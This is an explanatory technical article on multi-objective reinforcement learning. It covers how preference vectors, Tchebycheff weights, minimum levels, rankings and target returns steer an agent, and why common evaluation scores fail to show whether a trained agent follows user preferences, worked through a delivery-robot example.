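# Reliability of user preference specification in multi-objective reinforcement learning

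## What a preference vector is and what it is supposed to do

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in some environment, learns by trial and error to pursue several separately scored goals, called objectives. A delivery robot's objectives might be speed and safety. One way of behaving is rarely best on all objectives, so somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for another. A preference vector states that decision as a short list of numbers, one per objective. The user gives this list to the trained agent and can change it whenever the situation changes. The agent is then supposed to behave accordingly without further training. Whether it does has to be tested, but for a long time most researchers in the field measured other things instead.

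### Several rewards instead of one

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state at every step, which for the robot might be its position, its speed and any obstacles in its way. It picks an action, such as braking or turning left, and the environment responds with a new state and a numerical reward. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. In current systems it is a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a probability for each possible action. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run. Later rewards usually count for a little less, because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return, which is the average return over many runs.

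With one reward, any two policies can be ranked by their expected returns. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) covers the case where the reward at each step is a list with one entry per objective. Each policy then has a return vector, which lists the total reward it earns on average for each objective, and two return vectors may have no natural order.

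Suppose the delivery robot has four possible policies, scored on speed and safety with higher numbers better: Fast (10, 2), Brisk (8.5, 4), Balanced (7, 7) and Careful (2, 10). One return vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Each policy in the list is slower but safer than the one before it, so none dominates another. All four are on the Pareto front, the set of return vectors that no other available vector dominates. A fifth policy scoring (6, 6) would not be on the front, because Balanced is better on both objectives.

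These figures are averages, so they don't show how much results vary from trip to trip. A robot with a safety score of 7 could score 7 on every trip, or 10 on seven trips out of ten and 0 on the rest. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates why this matters with an example from medicine, where a patient cares about how their own treatment turns out more than about the average over many patients.

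The user needs a rule for choosing among the four. The usual rule is linear scalarisation, which multiplies the score on each objective by a weight and adds the results. The weights make up the preference vector, and they are normally zero or more and sum to one. For example, (0.8, 0.2) puts a weight of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on safety, so Fast scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4.

| Policy | Speed | Safety | Score at (0.8, 0.2) | Score at (0.5, 0.5) | Score at (0.2, 0.8) |
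|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 | **8.4** | 6 | 3.6 |
| Brisk | 8.5 | 4 | 7.6 | 6.25 | 4.9 |
| Balanced | 7 | 7 | 7 | **7** | 7 |
| Careful | 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 6 | **8.4** |

The vector (0.8, 0.2) sets an exchange rate at which one point of speed is worth four points of safety, and the best policy is the one with the highest total score at that rate. The weights are easy to misread as a request for 80 per cent of the top speed, or for caution on one trip in five. Brisk wins in none of the three columns because it is one of the points on the Pareto front that are not optimal under any weights.

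### From a library of policies to a single network

If the weights were known beforehand and never changed, ordinary reinforcement learning would be enough. The designer would multiply each reward by its weight at every step, add the results, and train on the sum. Because the order of addition doesn't matter, this gives the same total as applying the weights to the return vector at the end.

In practice, the weights do change, or nobody knows the right ones until the robot moves. *AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi et al., 2025) describes this problem in training animated and robotic characters to copy recorded human motions. The controllers had seven reward terms, including joint angles, velocities and smoothness. Finding weights that produce the intended motion takes trial and error, and with a standard method each trial requires retraining from scratch.

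An early remedy was to store learned policies and reuse them. In *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005) reasoned that a few good policies might work reasonably well for infinitely many possible weight vectors. When the weights changed, their agent stored its current policy with its return vector, then continued learning from the stored policy that scored highest under the new weights. The method worked on network routing and on a small problem named after Buridan's ass. However, it was tabular and needed a separate entry for each state, which is impractical when the states are camera images.

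*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019) replaces the library with one neural network that takes the weights as an input. The network estimates a vector of future returns for each action, and the agent takes the action whose vector scores highest under the current weights. A network trained only on the current weights may forget what it learned for earlier ones, so the paper trains it on each sampled experience under two weight vectors, the current one and a random one from the past. In the test problem, Minecart, a cart collects two kinds of ore and burns fuel while prices fluctuate. The space of weights divides into seven regions, each with a single best policy.

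In the same year, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan trained one network for all linear preferences at once in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019). A good solution found under one vector could improve the estimates for the others. Among other tests, they used a simulated restaurant-booking dialogue with success and brevity as the objectives. Their agent's share of successful conversations rose with the weight on success, while the share for agents trained on a single fixed reward stayed flat. Both groups fed in the weights as input, an idea Yang and colleagues credit to an older method, multi-objective fitted Q-iteration, which could not handle inputs as large as video frames.

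### How the training works

Such training produces a preference-conditioned policy, a single policy that takes both the state and the preference vector as input. Much of the recent work, especially on robots, trains this policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

At the start of each episode (one run of the task), the training program draws a random preference vector and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. The policy network receives this vector at every step. Alegre and colleagues draw evenly from all vectors that sum to one, so that the policy trains on every region of the space. *One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trains simulated humanoids to walk in different styles, draws from a distribution that favours lopsided vectors. It also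 keeps the basic task, walking at a target speed in a target direction, outside the vector at a fixed weight, so the user can change the style of the walk but cannot reduce the weight on walking itself.

A second network, the critic, learns to predict how much reward the policy will still collect from a given state. In the multi-objective case, it makes one prediction per objective. Some designs use one critic with several outputs, while *PCHC* (2026), another system for humanoid control, has separate critics for the task and for each objective. The predictions are unweighted totals, but the critic still needs the preference vector as input because the vector changes how the policy acts, and therefore how much reward it will collect from the same state (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026, *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*).

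The advantage of an action is the return that followed it minus the return the critic predicted. Suppose the robot stands in a doorway, and the critic predicts another 6 points of speed and 5 of safety. The robot cuts the corner and gets 7 and 3, so the advantage is (+1, −2). If the vector for that episode was (0.8, 0.2), the weighted advantage is 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4, and the update makes cutting the corner more likely under that vector. Under (0.2, 0.8), it would be 0.2 − 1.6 = −1.4, and the update would make cutting the corner less likely. Through such updates, the policy learns to act differently in the same doorway depending on the vector. However, both kinds of update change the same network parameters, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the network will learn a separate behavior for each vector.

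PPO adds a limit on how far one batch of experience can move the policy. Let r be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and A its advantage. The algorithm maximises the average of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

where "clip" cuts r off at the two bounds and ε is a small number such as 0.2. An action with a probability of 0.30 can rise to 0.36 or fall to 0.24; beyond that, a further push in the favoured direction brings no gain until the next batch. A change that makes matters worse still counts in full, because the formula takes the smaller of the two terms. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the algorithm on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. The clipped version with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the version without any limit −0.39.

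The doorway example applies the weights to the advantages, as *AMOR* does. A designer can instead apply them earlier, to the rewards, or later, after the clipping, and the choice affects how well a user can steer the trained agent.

After training, the parameters stay fixed and only the vector changes. Alegre and colleagues adjusted their seven weights by hand, without retraining between attempts, until a physical robot could perform highly dynamic motions.

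### From the user's wish to the robot's behaviour

The vector is a reliable control only if the user's wish, the numbers the user gives, the policy those numbers select, and the behaviour that policy produces all agree. A mismatch can arise at any step from wish to behaviour.

Users may not have settled on what they want. Roijers and colleagues imagine a new train line that would spoil a beautiful view. A planner may be unable to put a number on the loss, and the members of a committee may each have a different number in mind. Users may also have a clear preference that a rate of exchange between objectives can't express, as when the robot's owner wants it never to fall below a certain level of safety on any trip.

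Stating weights as numbers is also difficult because people must judge hypothetical trades, which Roijers and colleagues note can be much harder than choosing among real alternatives. The effect of a given number is hard to foresee too. Hayes and colleagues warn that doubling the reward for power output in a power plant need not double the output. In the delivery robot example, the owner wants something slightly faster than Balanced and raises the weight on speed from 0.5 to 0.6, but nothing changes because Balanced still has the highest score. At 0.65, Fast scores highest, so an agent that follows its instructions perfectly switches to the most dangerous policy on the list, and safety drops from 7 to 2.

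Then the agent has to select the right policy. In a single network, which does not store the policies separately, the input vector determines how the agent acts in every state, and that behavior is the selected policy. The selection is correct if no other available policy scores higher under the given weights. It can fail because the network never learned the right policy or associated it with the wrong vector. The network may also act almost the same for every vector, a fault that Ambadkar and colleagues call representational mode collapse.

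Finally, a preference vector may not produce the same behaviour outside the training environment. Alegre and colleagues report that smoothness usually needs a much higher weight on real hardware than in simulation, so a vector that gives fluid movement in simulation may give jerky movement on the robot. The scores can also leave out part of what they are meant to measure. For example, a safety reward that counts only collisions does not include cases where pedestrians had to jump aside.

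In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) define controllability, which other researchers call steerability, as the degree to which changes in the preference vector produce the desired changes in behaviour. They treat the agent as a mapping from each preference vector to the return vector it earns. For each objective, a function scores how well the returns follow the weights, and controllability is the average score over all preference vectors. They leave the choice of function open, but ask that returns depend on the weights in an orderly way and that different preferences lead to measurably different results.

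In the robot example, an ideal agent's speed score rises from 2 to 7 to 10 as the weight on speed goes from 0 to 1, with long flat stretches in between. These flat stretches are expected, because the same policy is best throughout each one. A drop in the speed score would indicate a fault, because adding weight to speed cannot make a slower policy preferable to a faster one that was already preferred.

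Such faults do occur, and an agent can have them on one objective but not another. De las Heras Molins and colleagues trained a preference-conditioned agent on a version of the game Snake with three objectives. Returns on one objective followed its weight almost perfectly, while returns on another tended to fall as its weight rose. Averaging over the objectives would have hidden this difference, which is a good reason to define controllability for each objective separately.

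Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization*, also found that existing agents could not be controlled precisely. Huang and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still hold that conditioning a policy on preferences does not by itself make it steerable, and they distinguish three kinds of failure. The intended behaviour may barely respond, the task may suffer (a humanoid changes its walking style and falls over), or changing the weight of one objective may affect others, which is called leakage. When speed and safety are the only objectives, some loss of safety is to be expected as speed increases. But the humanoids have five style objectives, and a user who increases the weight on arm swing has no reason to expect a different step width.

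## Choosing what the user may specify: weights, targets, limits or rankings

Before training starts, a designer has to decide what the user's numbers will mean, and most designers choose weights. A poor choice of meaning can make an agent hard to steer even if training goes well.

### Jumps and dead zones

Suppose the delivery robot has been trained perfectly, so that it always follows the policy with the highest weighted score. Its owner uses a slider to set the weight on speed, w, and the weight on safety is 1 − w. The Fast policy then scores 2 + 8w, Brisk 4 + 4.5w, Balanced 7 and Careful 10 − 8w.

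Careful has the highest score until w reaches 0.375, Balanced from there to 0.625, and Fast above that, so the robot's behaviour changes only twice as the owner moves the slider from one end to the other. Brisk never has the highest score. It comes closest at 0.625, where it scores 6.81 and Balanced and Fast both score 7.

The same thing happens in much larger problems. A policy's return vector is fixed, so its weighted score plotted against w is a straight line. The best available score at each w is the highest of these lines, and together these best scores form a curve that is piecewise linear and convex, meaning that it consists of straight pieces and only bends upwards. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any number of objectives. The results stay the same along each straight piece, where one return vector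 remains best, and change all at once at a bend. With two objectives, the slope of a piece is the speed return minus the safety return, which is −8 for Careful, 0 for Balanced and +8 for Fast. The slope can only rise as w increases, so more weight on speed never gives a slower robot, but the slope can rise by any amount at a bend.

The size of the steps depends on the shape of the Pareto front. If the available policies form a smooth curve that bulges outwards, each slider position selects a slightly different policy, as the owner would hope. If the front has a dent, the slider skips the policies in it. Brisk lies in a dent because the straight line from Balanced to Fast passes through (8.5, 4.5), half a point of safety above it. Roijers and colleagues define the convex hull as the set of policies that are best under at least one weight vector, so Brisk is on the Pareto front but not on the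 hull.

The policies that cannot be chosen by setting weights are often compromises. Roijers and colleagues imagine a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients, but if its yields are low enough, no pair of mineral prices used as weights will give it the highest total value.

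In Deep Sea Treasure, a common test problem, a submarine collects one of ten treasures, and the more valuable ones take longer to reach. In the original version, all ten outcomes are on the Pareto front, but eight of them lie in a dent. Dornheim (2022), in *gTLO*, trained a network that took weights as input and tested it with 100 evenly spaced weight vectors. In each of ten training runs, the network produced only the two extreme outcomes and missed the eight in the dent.

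Even a policy on the hull may be optimal for such a narrow range of weights that a user never finds it. In *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) used treasure values that make more of the outcomes reachable with weights. They trained 101 policies, one for each weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and these reached eight of the ten outcomes. The researchers expected that better-chosen weights would have found the other two.

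### What randomising adds

So far the robot has always followed a single policy. It could instead toss a coin before each trip and drive Fast on heads and Balanced on tails. Over many trips it would average (8.5, 4.5), which is as quick as Brisk and safer. By changing the coin's bias, it could average any point on the line between the two policies, and the dent would disappear.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this result for policies that randomise their actions in each state. They show that the set of achievable return vectors is convex (it has no dents), so every point on the front is optimal under some weight vector. Researchers had believed for more than a decade that the set could have an irregular shape. The common claim that weights cannot reach the whole front is true only of agents that may not randomise.

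However, even if a point is optimal under some weight vector, a user may not be able to select it reliably by setting the weights. The half-and-half mix of Fast and Balanced is optimal only at w = 0.625, where Fast, Balanced and every mixture of them score 7, so the optimiser may return any of them. At 0.62 pure Balanced scores higher than the mix, and at 0.63 pure Fast does. Lu and colleagues point out that almost all weight vectors lead to a corner of the achievable set, and that the rare ones that don't may produce an arbitrary mixture.

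In an example from Park and colleagues, an agent gives equal weight to two objectives and has three actions, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The first two actions tie with a weighted score of 1.5, and the third scores 1. An agent that always takes the same one of the top two gets nothing on one objective, although choosing between them at random would average 1.5 on each.

One way to break such ties is to reward the agent for randomness. Lu and colleagues add a bonus to the reward equal to the entropy of the action probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, multiplied by a factor α. For the robot, if the bonus applies to the choice among the four policies and α is 0.5, raising w from 0.60 to 0.65 raises average speed from 8.2 to 8.7 and lowers average safety from 4.8 to 4.0. Without the bonus, the same change switches the robot entirely from Balanced to Fast. The drawback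 is that the robot now sometimes drives Brisk or Careful when a mixture of Fast and Balanced would be better. At an average speed of 8.2, such a mixture would have an average safety of 5.0 instead of 4.8.

Lu and colleagues tested four values of α on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Training became faster and steadier as α rose, but final performance fell at the highest value, 0.8. They kept all weight vectors fairly close to equal weighting, so the experiment provides little evidence about lopsided preferences.

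Whether randomising is acceptable depends on the task. The robot that averages 4.5 on safety still drives half its trips under a policy that averages 2. Roijers and colleagues doubt that a doctor should toss a coin to choose a treatment. Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022), in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, give the example of a hydroelectric plant whose managers do not want a policy that might drain the reservoir, even if it is optimal on average.

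### The unit problem

A weight on speed is meaningless without a fixed unit of speed. If an engineer switches to a unit one-twentieth the size, every speed figure becomes 20 times larger and Fast scores (200, 2). The robot and the streets stay the same, but Careful now wins for speed weights below 0.029, Balanced between 0.029 and 0.077, and Fast above 0.077. If the owner leaves the slider at 0.5, the robot switches from Balanced to Fast. To restore the old exchange rate and behaviour, the owner would have to enter 0.048.

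Abdolmaleki and colleagues at DeepMind tested an agent with two objectives and three actions: left, up and right. "Right" was best for the first objective, "left" was best for the second, and "up" was a compromise. When rewards for the two objectives were similar in size, the weights worked as intended. Equal weights led to "up", weights of (0.9, 0.1) to "right" and (0.1, 0.9) to "left". The researchers then multiplied all rewards for the first objective by 20, and the agent chose "right" under all three settings, including (0.1, 0.9).

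Their remedy is to let the user limit how strongly each objective may influence the policy update, instead of weighting its rewards. At every update, the algorithm works out, for each objective k separately, how the action probabilities should change to improve that objective alone:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp( Q / η ),

where Q is the return on objective k that the agent expects after the action, and η is a scaling factor. The algorithm sets η so that the new probabilities differ from the old ones by no more than a limit ε, which the user chooses for each objective. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Finally, it fits a single policy to the results for all objectives. If the rewards for one objective become 20 times larger, its η becomes 20 times larger too, and the ratio Q /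 η stays the same.

In the three-action test, limits of (0.01, 0.01), (0.01, 0.002) and (0.002, 0.01) produced the three intended behaviours both before and after the rescaling. The agent's behaviour also changed more gradually. With the first limit fixed at 0.01, raising the second from 0 to 0.01 moved the agent from always choosing "right", through mixtures of actions, to always choosing "up". In a harder test, a simulated humanoid had to run while saving energy. When the energy penalty became ten times larger, none of the weighted agents ran well any more, while the agents with influence limits still did.

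A limit such as 0.002 controls how strongly an objective influences training, but it does not correspond to any particular exchange rate between the final results. Because the method ignores scale, it also can't distinguish an objective recorded in small numbers from one with little at stake. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained a new policy for each setting, so a user could not change the limits afterwards. They left a single policy conditioned on the limits to future work.

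A simpler remedy is for the designer to normalise each objective, subtracting its lowest score and dividing by its range so that it runs from 0 to 1. Both of the robot's objectives run from 2 to 10, and normalising them cancels the factor of 20 exactly.

But the designer still has to decide which policies count towards the range. Suppose an early test policy crashed so often that its safety score was −30. Including it stretches the safety range from 8 to 40, which makes equal weights on the normalised scores equivalent to a speed weight of 0.83 on the original ones. The robot then drives Fast because of a policy that nobody would use. Normalisation also builds in the assumption that going from worst to best matters equally on every objective, which the user may not share. It does not remove dents either, because Brisk stays below the line from Balanced to Fast when an axis is stretched.

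### Distance from an ideal point

Tchebycheff scalarisation keeps the weights but uses a different rule to select a policy. The designer first sets an ideal point, usually the best score achievable on each objective separately. For the robot this is (10, 10), which no single policy reaches. For each policy, the rule multiplies the shortfall from the ideal on each objective by that objective's weight and takes the larger of the two products. It then selects the policy for which this larger product is smallest.

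With weights of 0.75 on speed and 0.25 on safety, Fast's shortfalls of 0 and 8 become weighted shortfalls of 0 and 2. The weighted shortfalls are 1.125 and 1.5 for Brisk, 2.25 and 0.75 for Balanced, and 6 and 0 for Careful. Brisk is selected because its largest weighted shortfall is 1.5, compared with 2 for Fast, 2.25 for Balanced and 6 for Careful. Linear scalarisation with the same weights selects Fast, which scores 8 against 7.375 for Brisk.

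| Policy | Speed weights that select it: linear | Linear, speed figures 20 times larger | Tchebycheff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | below 0.375 | below 0.029 | below 0.273 |
| Balanced | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.029 to 0.077 | 0.273 to 0.667 |
| Brisk | never | never | 0.667 to 0.842 |
| Fast | above 0.625 | above 0.077 | above 0.842 |

With four policies there must still be steps, but each policy now has its own stretch of the slider. If the robot may randomise, the steps disappear. At a speed weight of 0.75 the rule selects a mixture of 43 per cent Fast and 57 per cent Balanced, and at 0.76 the share of Fast is 45 per cent. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove that Tchebycheff weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy whether or not the agent may randomise. They also prove that, with suitably chosen weights, all the policies that tie for best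 have the same returns. This avoids the problem at 0.625, where linear weights left the mixture undetermined, and is the main reason they consider the method more controllable.

The rule depends heavily on the ideal point. If the designer overestimates the top speed and sets the ideal at (12, 10), Fast's largest weighted shortfall is still 2 but Brisk's rises to 2.625, so the same weights now select Fast. The rule is also as sensitive to units as linear weights are, unless the designer normalises first.

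The rule can also choose a policy that is worse on one objective and no better on the other. Suppose the robot had a fifth policy at (7, 6), which is worse than Balanced. With a speed weight of 0.6, both policies have a largest weighted shortfall of 1.8, on speed, so the rule ranks them equally. Roijers and colleagues describe a version that breaks such ties by adding a small multiple of all the shortfalls. Qiu and colleagues prove that a smoothed version, which gives every shortfall some influence, also rules out the worse policy as long as all weights are positive.

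Training is harder as well. With linear weights, the designer can score each step and add up the results. Roijers and colleagues show why this fails for Tchebycheff. If the ideal is (3, 3) and an agent earns (0, 3) and then (3, 0), its total equals the ideal, but scoring the two steps separately produces a penalty of about 3. The best action may also depend on what the agent has already earned. Suppose an agent should make the smaller of its two totals as large as possible, and can now earn either (4, 4) or (0, 5). If it already has (3, 3), it should take (4, 4) and finish with (7, 7). If it has (5, 0), it should take (0, 5) and finish with (5, 5). A policy based only on the current state can't make the right choice in both cases.

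Researchers are still developing suitable training methods. Qiu and colleagues' algorithms cover only agents that may randomise. More recently, Hairi, Yang and colleagues proposed a Tchebycheff method that trains a policy together with a critic, in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

A related rule, max-min, uses no weights and makes the lowest score as high as possible. The robot's lowest scores are 2 for Fast, 4 for Brisk, 7 for Balanced and 2 for Careful, so it drives Balanced. Park and colleagues recommend the rule where fairness between objectives matters, because a weighted sum can leave one return very small even when the weights look sensible. In its plain form, max-min has no settings for the user to adjust.

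### Minimum levels and strict rankings

An owner who wants a robot that is quick but not reckless may find it easier to state a limit. Requiring a safety score of at least 4 excludes Fast and selects Brisk, the fastest of the remaining three policies. Raising the limit above 4, up to 7, selects Balanced, and raising it above 7, up to 10, selects Careful. Every policy is reachable, and the owner can tell what a limit of 4 means without knowing how the other policies score.

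Dornheim trained a network that takes such limits as input, using a rule called thresholded lexicographic ordering. At each step, the agent estimates the return on every objective for each possible action. It then takes the fastest action that meets the safety limit, or the safest action if none does. On the original Deep Sea Treasure problem, the network with limits found an average of 98 per cent of the ten outcomes, whereas weights had found two. In a second test, a simulated machine pressed sheet metal into cups, with even walls and low material use as the objectives. Weights again missed the middle of the front, while limits covered the whole range well.

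Under this rule, only the limit matters until the robot meets it, and any further safety counts for nothing. The rule therefore ranks a policy at (8.6, 4) above one at (8.5, 9), and few owners would agree. An impossible limit causes a problem that is harder to notice. If the owner enters 11, the robot falls back on Careful and appears to obey. In the robot example the limit also applies to the average, so a robot with an average safety of 4 can still have terrible trips.

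Users may not know which limits are realistic. Abdolmaleki and colleagues point out that it is difficult to say beforehand how much effort a robot's motors will need for a task. Dornheim's method also restricts where limits can be used, because it works only for tasks that end, and only if the reward subject to the limit arrives at the last step. A treasure fits this condition, but safety points that build up along the way do not, so the designer would have to keep a running total of them as part of the state and give it as a reward at the end of the trip.

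A strict ranking requires even less of the user, who only has to put the objectives in order. The robot drives Careful if safety comes first and Fast if speed does. It never chooses Balanced or Brisk, because the second objective matters only when two policies tie exactly on the first. With safety first, a policy at (0, 10.01) would beat Careful at (2, 10), even though the robot would never deliver anything. Exact ties almost never occur because an agent works with estimates, so in practice it ignores every objective except the first.

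Allowing some slack makes rankings more useful. If the owner ranks safety first but accepts a loss of up to 3 points from the best achievable safety score, every policy that scores at least 7 on safety qualifies, and the robot drives Balanced. This again sets a minimum level, but the owner sets it relative to the best achievable score and so doesn't need to know that score.

### Asking for a result

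Reymond and colleagues let the user specify the desired result as a target return for each objective. Their Pareto-conditioned network takes as input the current state, the vector of target returns and the number of steps in which to reach them. It is trained by supervised learning on the agent's practice episodes. For each step of an episode, the input is the state, the rewards the agent collected from there to the end, and the number of steps it took to collect them. The correct output is the action the agent took. The network thus learns which action to take in a given state to reach a given result.

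When the robot's owner enters the target (8.5, 4), the robot should drive Brisk. During the trip, the program subtracts each reward from the target. If the robot has earned (5, 1) by the halfway point, its target for the rest is (3.5, 3), so it has to drive more safely in the second half. With weights, a careless start would not lead the robot to drive more safely later.

The network does not add up weighted scores, so it can find outcomes in concave parts of the front. On the original Deep Sea Treasure problem, it found all ten outcomes, while a method that trained separate policies with different weights found only the extremes. Reymond and colleagues also tested it on an artificial problem with up to nine objectives. *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022) applies a similar network to epidemic control. *Scalable Multi-Objective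 Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (2024) adapts it to concentrate on the part of the front where outcomes are more even across the objectives.

However, an owner can also enter (10, 10). No practice trip produced that result, so the network has no example of it, but it still outputs an action at every step. Reymond and colleagues expect the network to be reliable only for targets at most marginally higher than the results in its training data. Their training procedure stays within this limit by taking a result the agent has already achieved and raising the target on a single objective by no more than one standard deviation of the best results so far.

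A target can also be too modest. If earlier trips scored (5, 5) and the owner asks for that, a network that follows the request exactly will drive worse than Balanced on both objectives. Reymond and colleagues intend users to choose from a menu of results that the agent has achieved, with the inferior ones removed. This prevents both mistakes, but the menu can go out of date. A result of (8.5, 4) measured on dry roads may be impossible in snow, whereas there is still a best policy in snow for any weights.

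Users can also describe a target more loosely. *PMGDA* (Zhang, Lin and Zhang, 2024) searches for solutions that have an exact ratio between the objectives, or that keep every objective within a range the user sets. It uses losses, where lower is better. If losses are shortfalls from (10, 10), Brisk has a loss of 1.5 on speed and 6 on safety, so a requested ratio of 1 to 4 selects it. None of the four policies has a ratio of 1 to 3, so the robot could meet that request only by mixing policies or performing worse than necessary. Ranges, such as scores of 8 to 9 for speed and 3 to 5 for safety, are easier to satisfy and also lead to Brisk.

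### Matching the input to the wish

Weights are the right input when the user has a real exchange rate between objectives. Roijers and colleagues describe a transport system that must buy pollution credits at a price that changes daily. The operator can convert delays and pollution into money and set the weights from the prices. The chosen plan may change abruptly when the price crosses a certain value, which is correct behavior if a different plan has become the cheapest. The designer should still state the units beside the slider and keep them fixed.

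Many users who move a slider have no exchange rate in mind and only want somewhat more of one thing. For them, Tchebycheff weights on normalised scores usually work better, because they can reach compromises that linear weights skip. If the designer must keep linear weights, replacing the continuous slider with one button for each distinct behaviour lets users choose among real options. The robot would have three buttons, each labelled with the expected speed and safety of its behaviour.

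Users who want at least a certain amount of something need a minimum level, which they can set themselves or the designer can fix so that they can't change it. Users with a clear order of priority need a ranking, almost always one with slack rather than a strict one. Targets suit users who already know the result they need, in an environment that stays close to the one in which the agent trained.

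These inputs can also be combined. If the designer requires a safety score of at least 4 and leaves the rest to linear weights, Fast is ruled out and Brisk becomes the best policy for every speed weight above 0.667. An owner who sets the slider to 0.8 then gets Brisk instead of Fast, which has half the safety score.

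## Why the usual scores do not show whether an agent obeys

Once a designer has decided what the user's numbers mean, someone has to check that the trained agent follows them. Most papers in the field instead run the agent under many preference vectors, collect the return vectors it earns, and score the collection without regard to which preference led to which result. As de las Heras Molins and colleagues point out, only a few papers measure how well an agent adapts to preferences, and those report one figure for all objectives together.

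Three delivery robots show what such scores miss. Their owner tests each with the vectors (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8), which give the weight on speed first and the weight on safety second. The obedient robot responds with Fast (10, 2), Balanced (7, 7) and Careful (2, 10), respectively. The reversed robot has learned the same three policies but attached them to the wrong vectors, so it drives Careful when the owner wants speed and Fast when the owner wants safety. The blind robot ignores the vector and always follows one policy, but that policy scores (8, 8), which beats Balanced on both objectives.

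### Hypervolume and sparsity

Papers probably report hypervolume more often than any other score. With two objectives, it is an area. The researcher picks a reference point worse than any result of interest, draws a rectangle from there to each return vector, and measures the area that the rectangles cover together. With three objectives, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume.

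If the reference point is (0, 0), the obedient robot's rectangles cover an area of 61. The reversed robot earns the same three return vectors, so its area is also 61. The blind robot's only rectangle covers 8 × 8 = 64, the largest area of the three.

The ranking depends on the reference point. With the reference point moved to (−10, −10), the obedient robot scores 361 and the blind one 324, because a distant reference point adds more area for extreme results such as Fast and Careful. Neither reference point distinguishes the obedient robot from the reversed one.

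Sparsity measures the gaps between results. For each objective, the researcher sorts the returns, squares the difference between each pair of neighbours and adds up the squares. Sparsity is the total over all objectives divided by one less than the number of results. Lower is better, because closely spaced results give the user a finer choice. The obedient robot's speeds of 2, 7 and 10 contribute 25 + 9 = 34, its safety scores contribute another 34, and its sparsity is 68 / 2 = 34. The reversed robot again gets the same figure. The blind robot's results differ only by chance from one test to the next, so its sparsity is close to zero, a better score than the obedient robot's.

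### Two quantities called expected utility

Expected utility brings the preferences back in. The utility of a result is its weighted score, and the researcher averages this over many preference vectors. There are two ways to do so:

set-based expected utility = average over w of the highest w · v among all results v in the set

paired expected utility = average over w of w · v(w)

Here w is a preference vector, v(w) is the return vector the agent earned when given w, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

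For the obedient robot, both formulas give (8.4 + 7 + 8.4) / 3 = 7.93. The reversed robot also has a set-based utility of 7.93, because its set includes Fast, which the set-based formula counts for the owner who wants speed. That owner actually gets Careful, worth 3.6, so the paired utility is 4.73.

The set-based version makes sense for a library of stored policies, from which a program can pick the best one for the current weights. A preference-conditioned network has no separate program to do this, so the result depends on how the network itself responds to the weights. De las Heras Molins and colleagues therefore warn that the set-based figure can be higher than anything the user will get. The gap between the two figures, 3.2 points for the reversed robot, is the loss from bad steering. An owner who knew about the fault could recover those points by testing the robot under many vectors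 and recording which one to enter for each wish.

Paired expected utility still doesn't show that the blind robot fails to respond to the slider. The blind robot earns 8 under every vector, slightly more than the obedient robot's average, so an owner who cares only about the average over these three vectors should buy it.

Papers don't always make clear which quantity they mean. De las Heras Molins and colleagues define expected utility with the maximum, but when they describe how they calculated it, they mention only the full set of returns and 30 weight vectors, which fits either quantity. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains its agent on the paired quantity and calls it "scalarized expected return". A reader comparing published figures has to check whether the formula includes the maximum, or look for the code.

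### Comparing directions

Cosine similarity treats the preference vector and the return vector as two arrows starting from the same point. It equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

cosine similarity = w · v / (length of w × length of v)

This score does use the pairs, and Yang and colleagues, among others, used it to measure controllability in their 2025 work on preference-controllable agents. The obedient robot averages 0.999 over the three vectors and the reversed one 0.619. The blind robot gets 0.905, which would look respectable in a results table. It scores this high because, when no return is negative, all the arrows lie in the same quarter of the plane, and an arrow through the middle is never far from any of them.

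The cosine also does not show the direction of an error. Under equal weights, a robot that drives Fast and one that drives Careful both score 0.83, although one is too quick and the other too slow.

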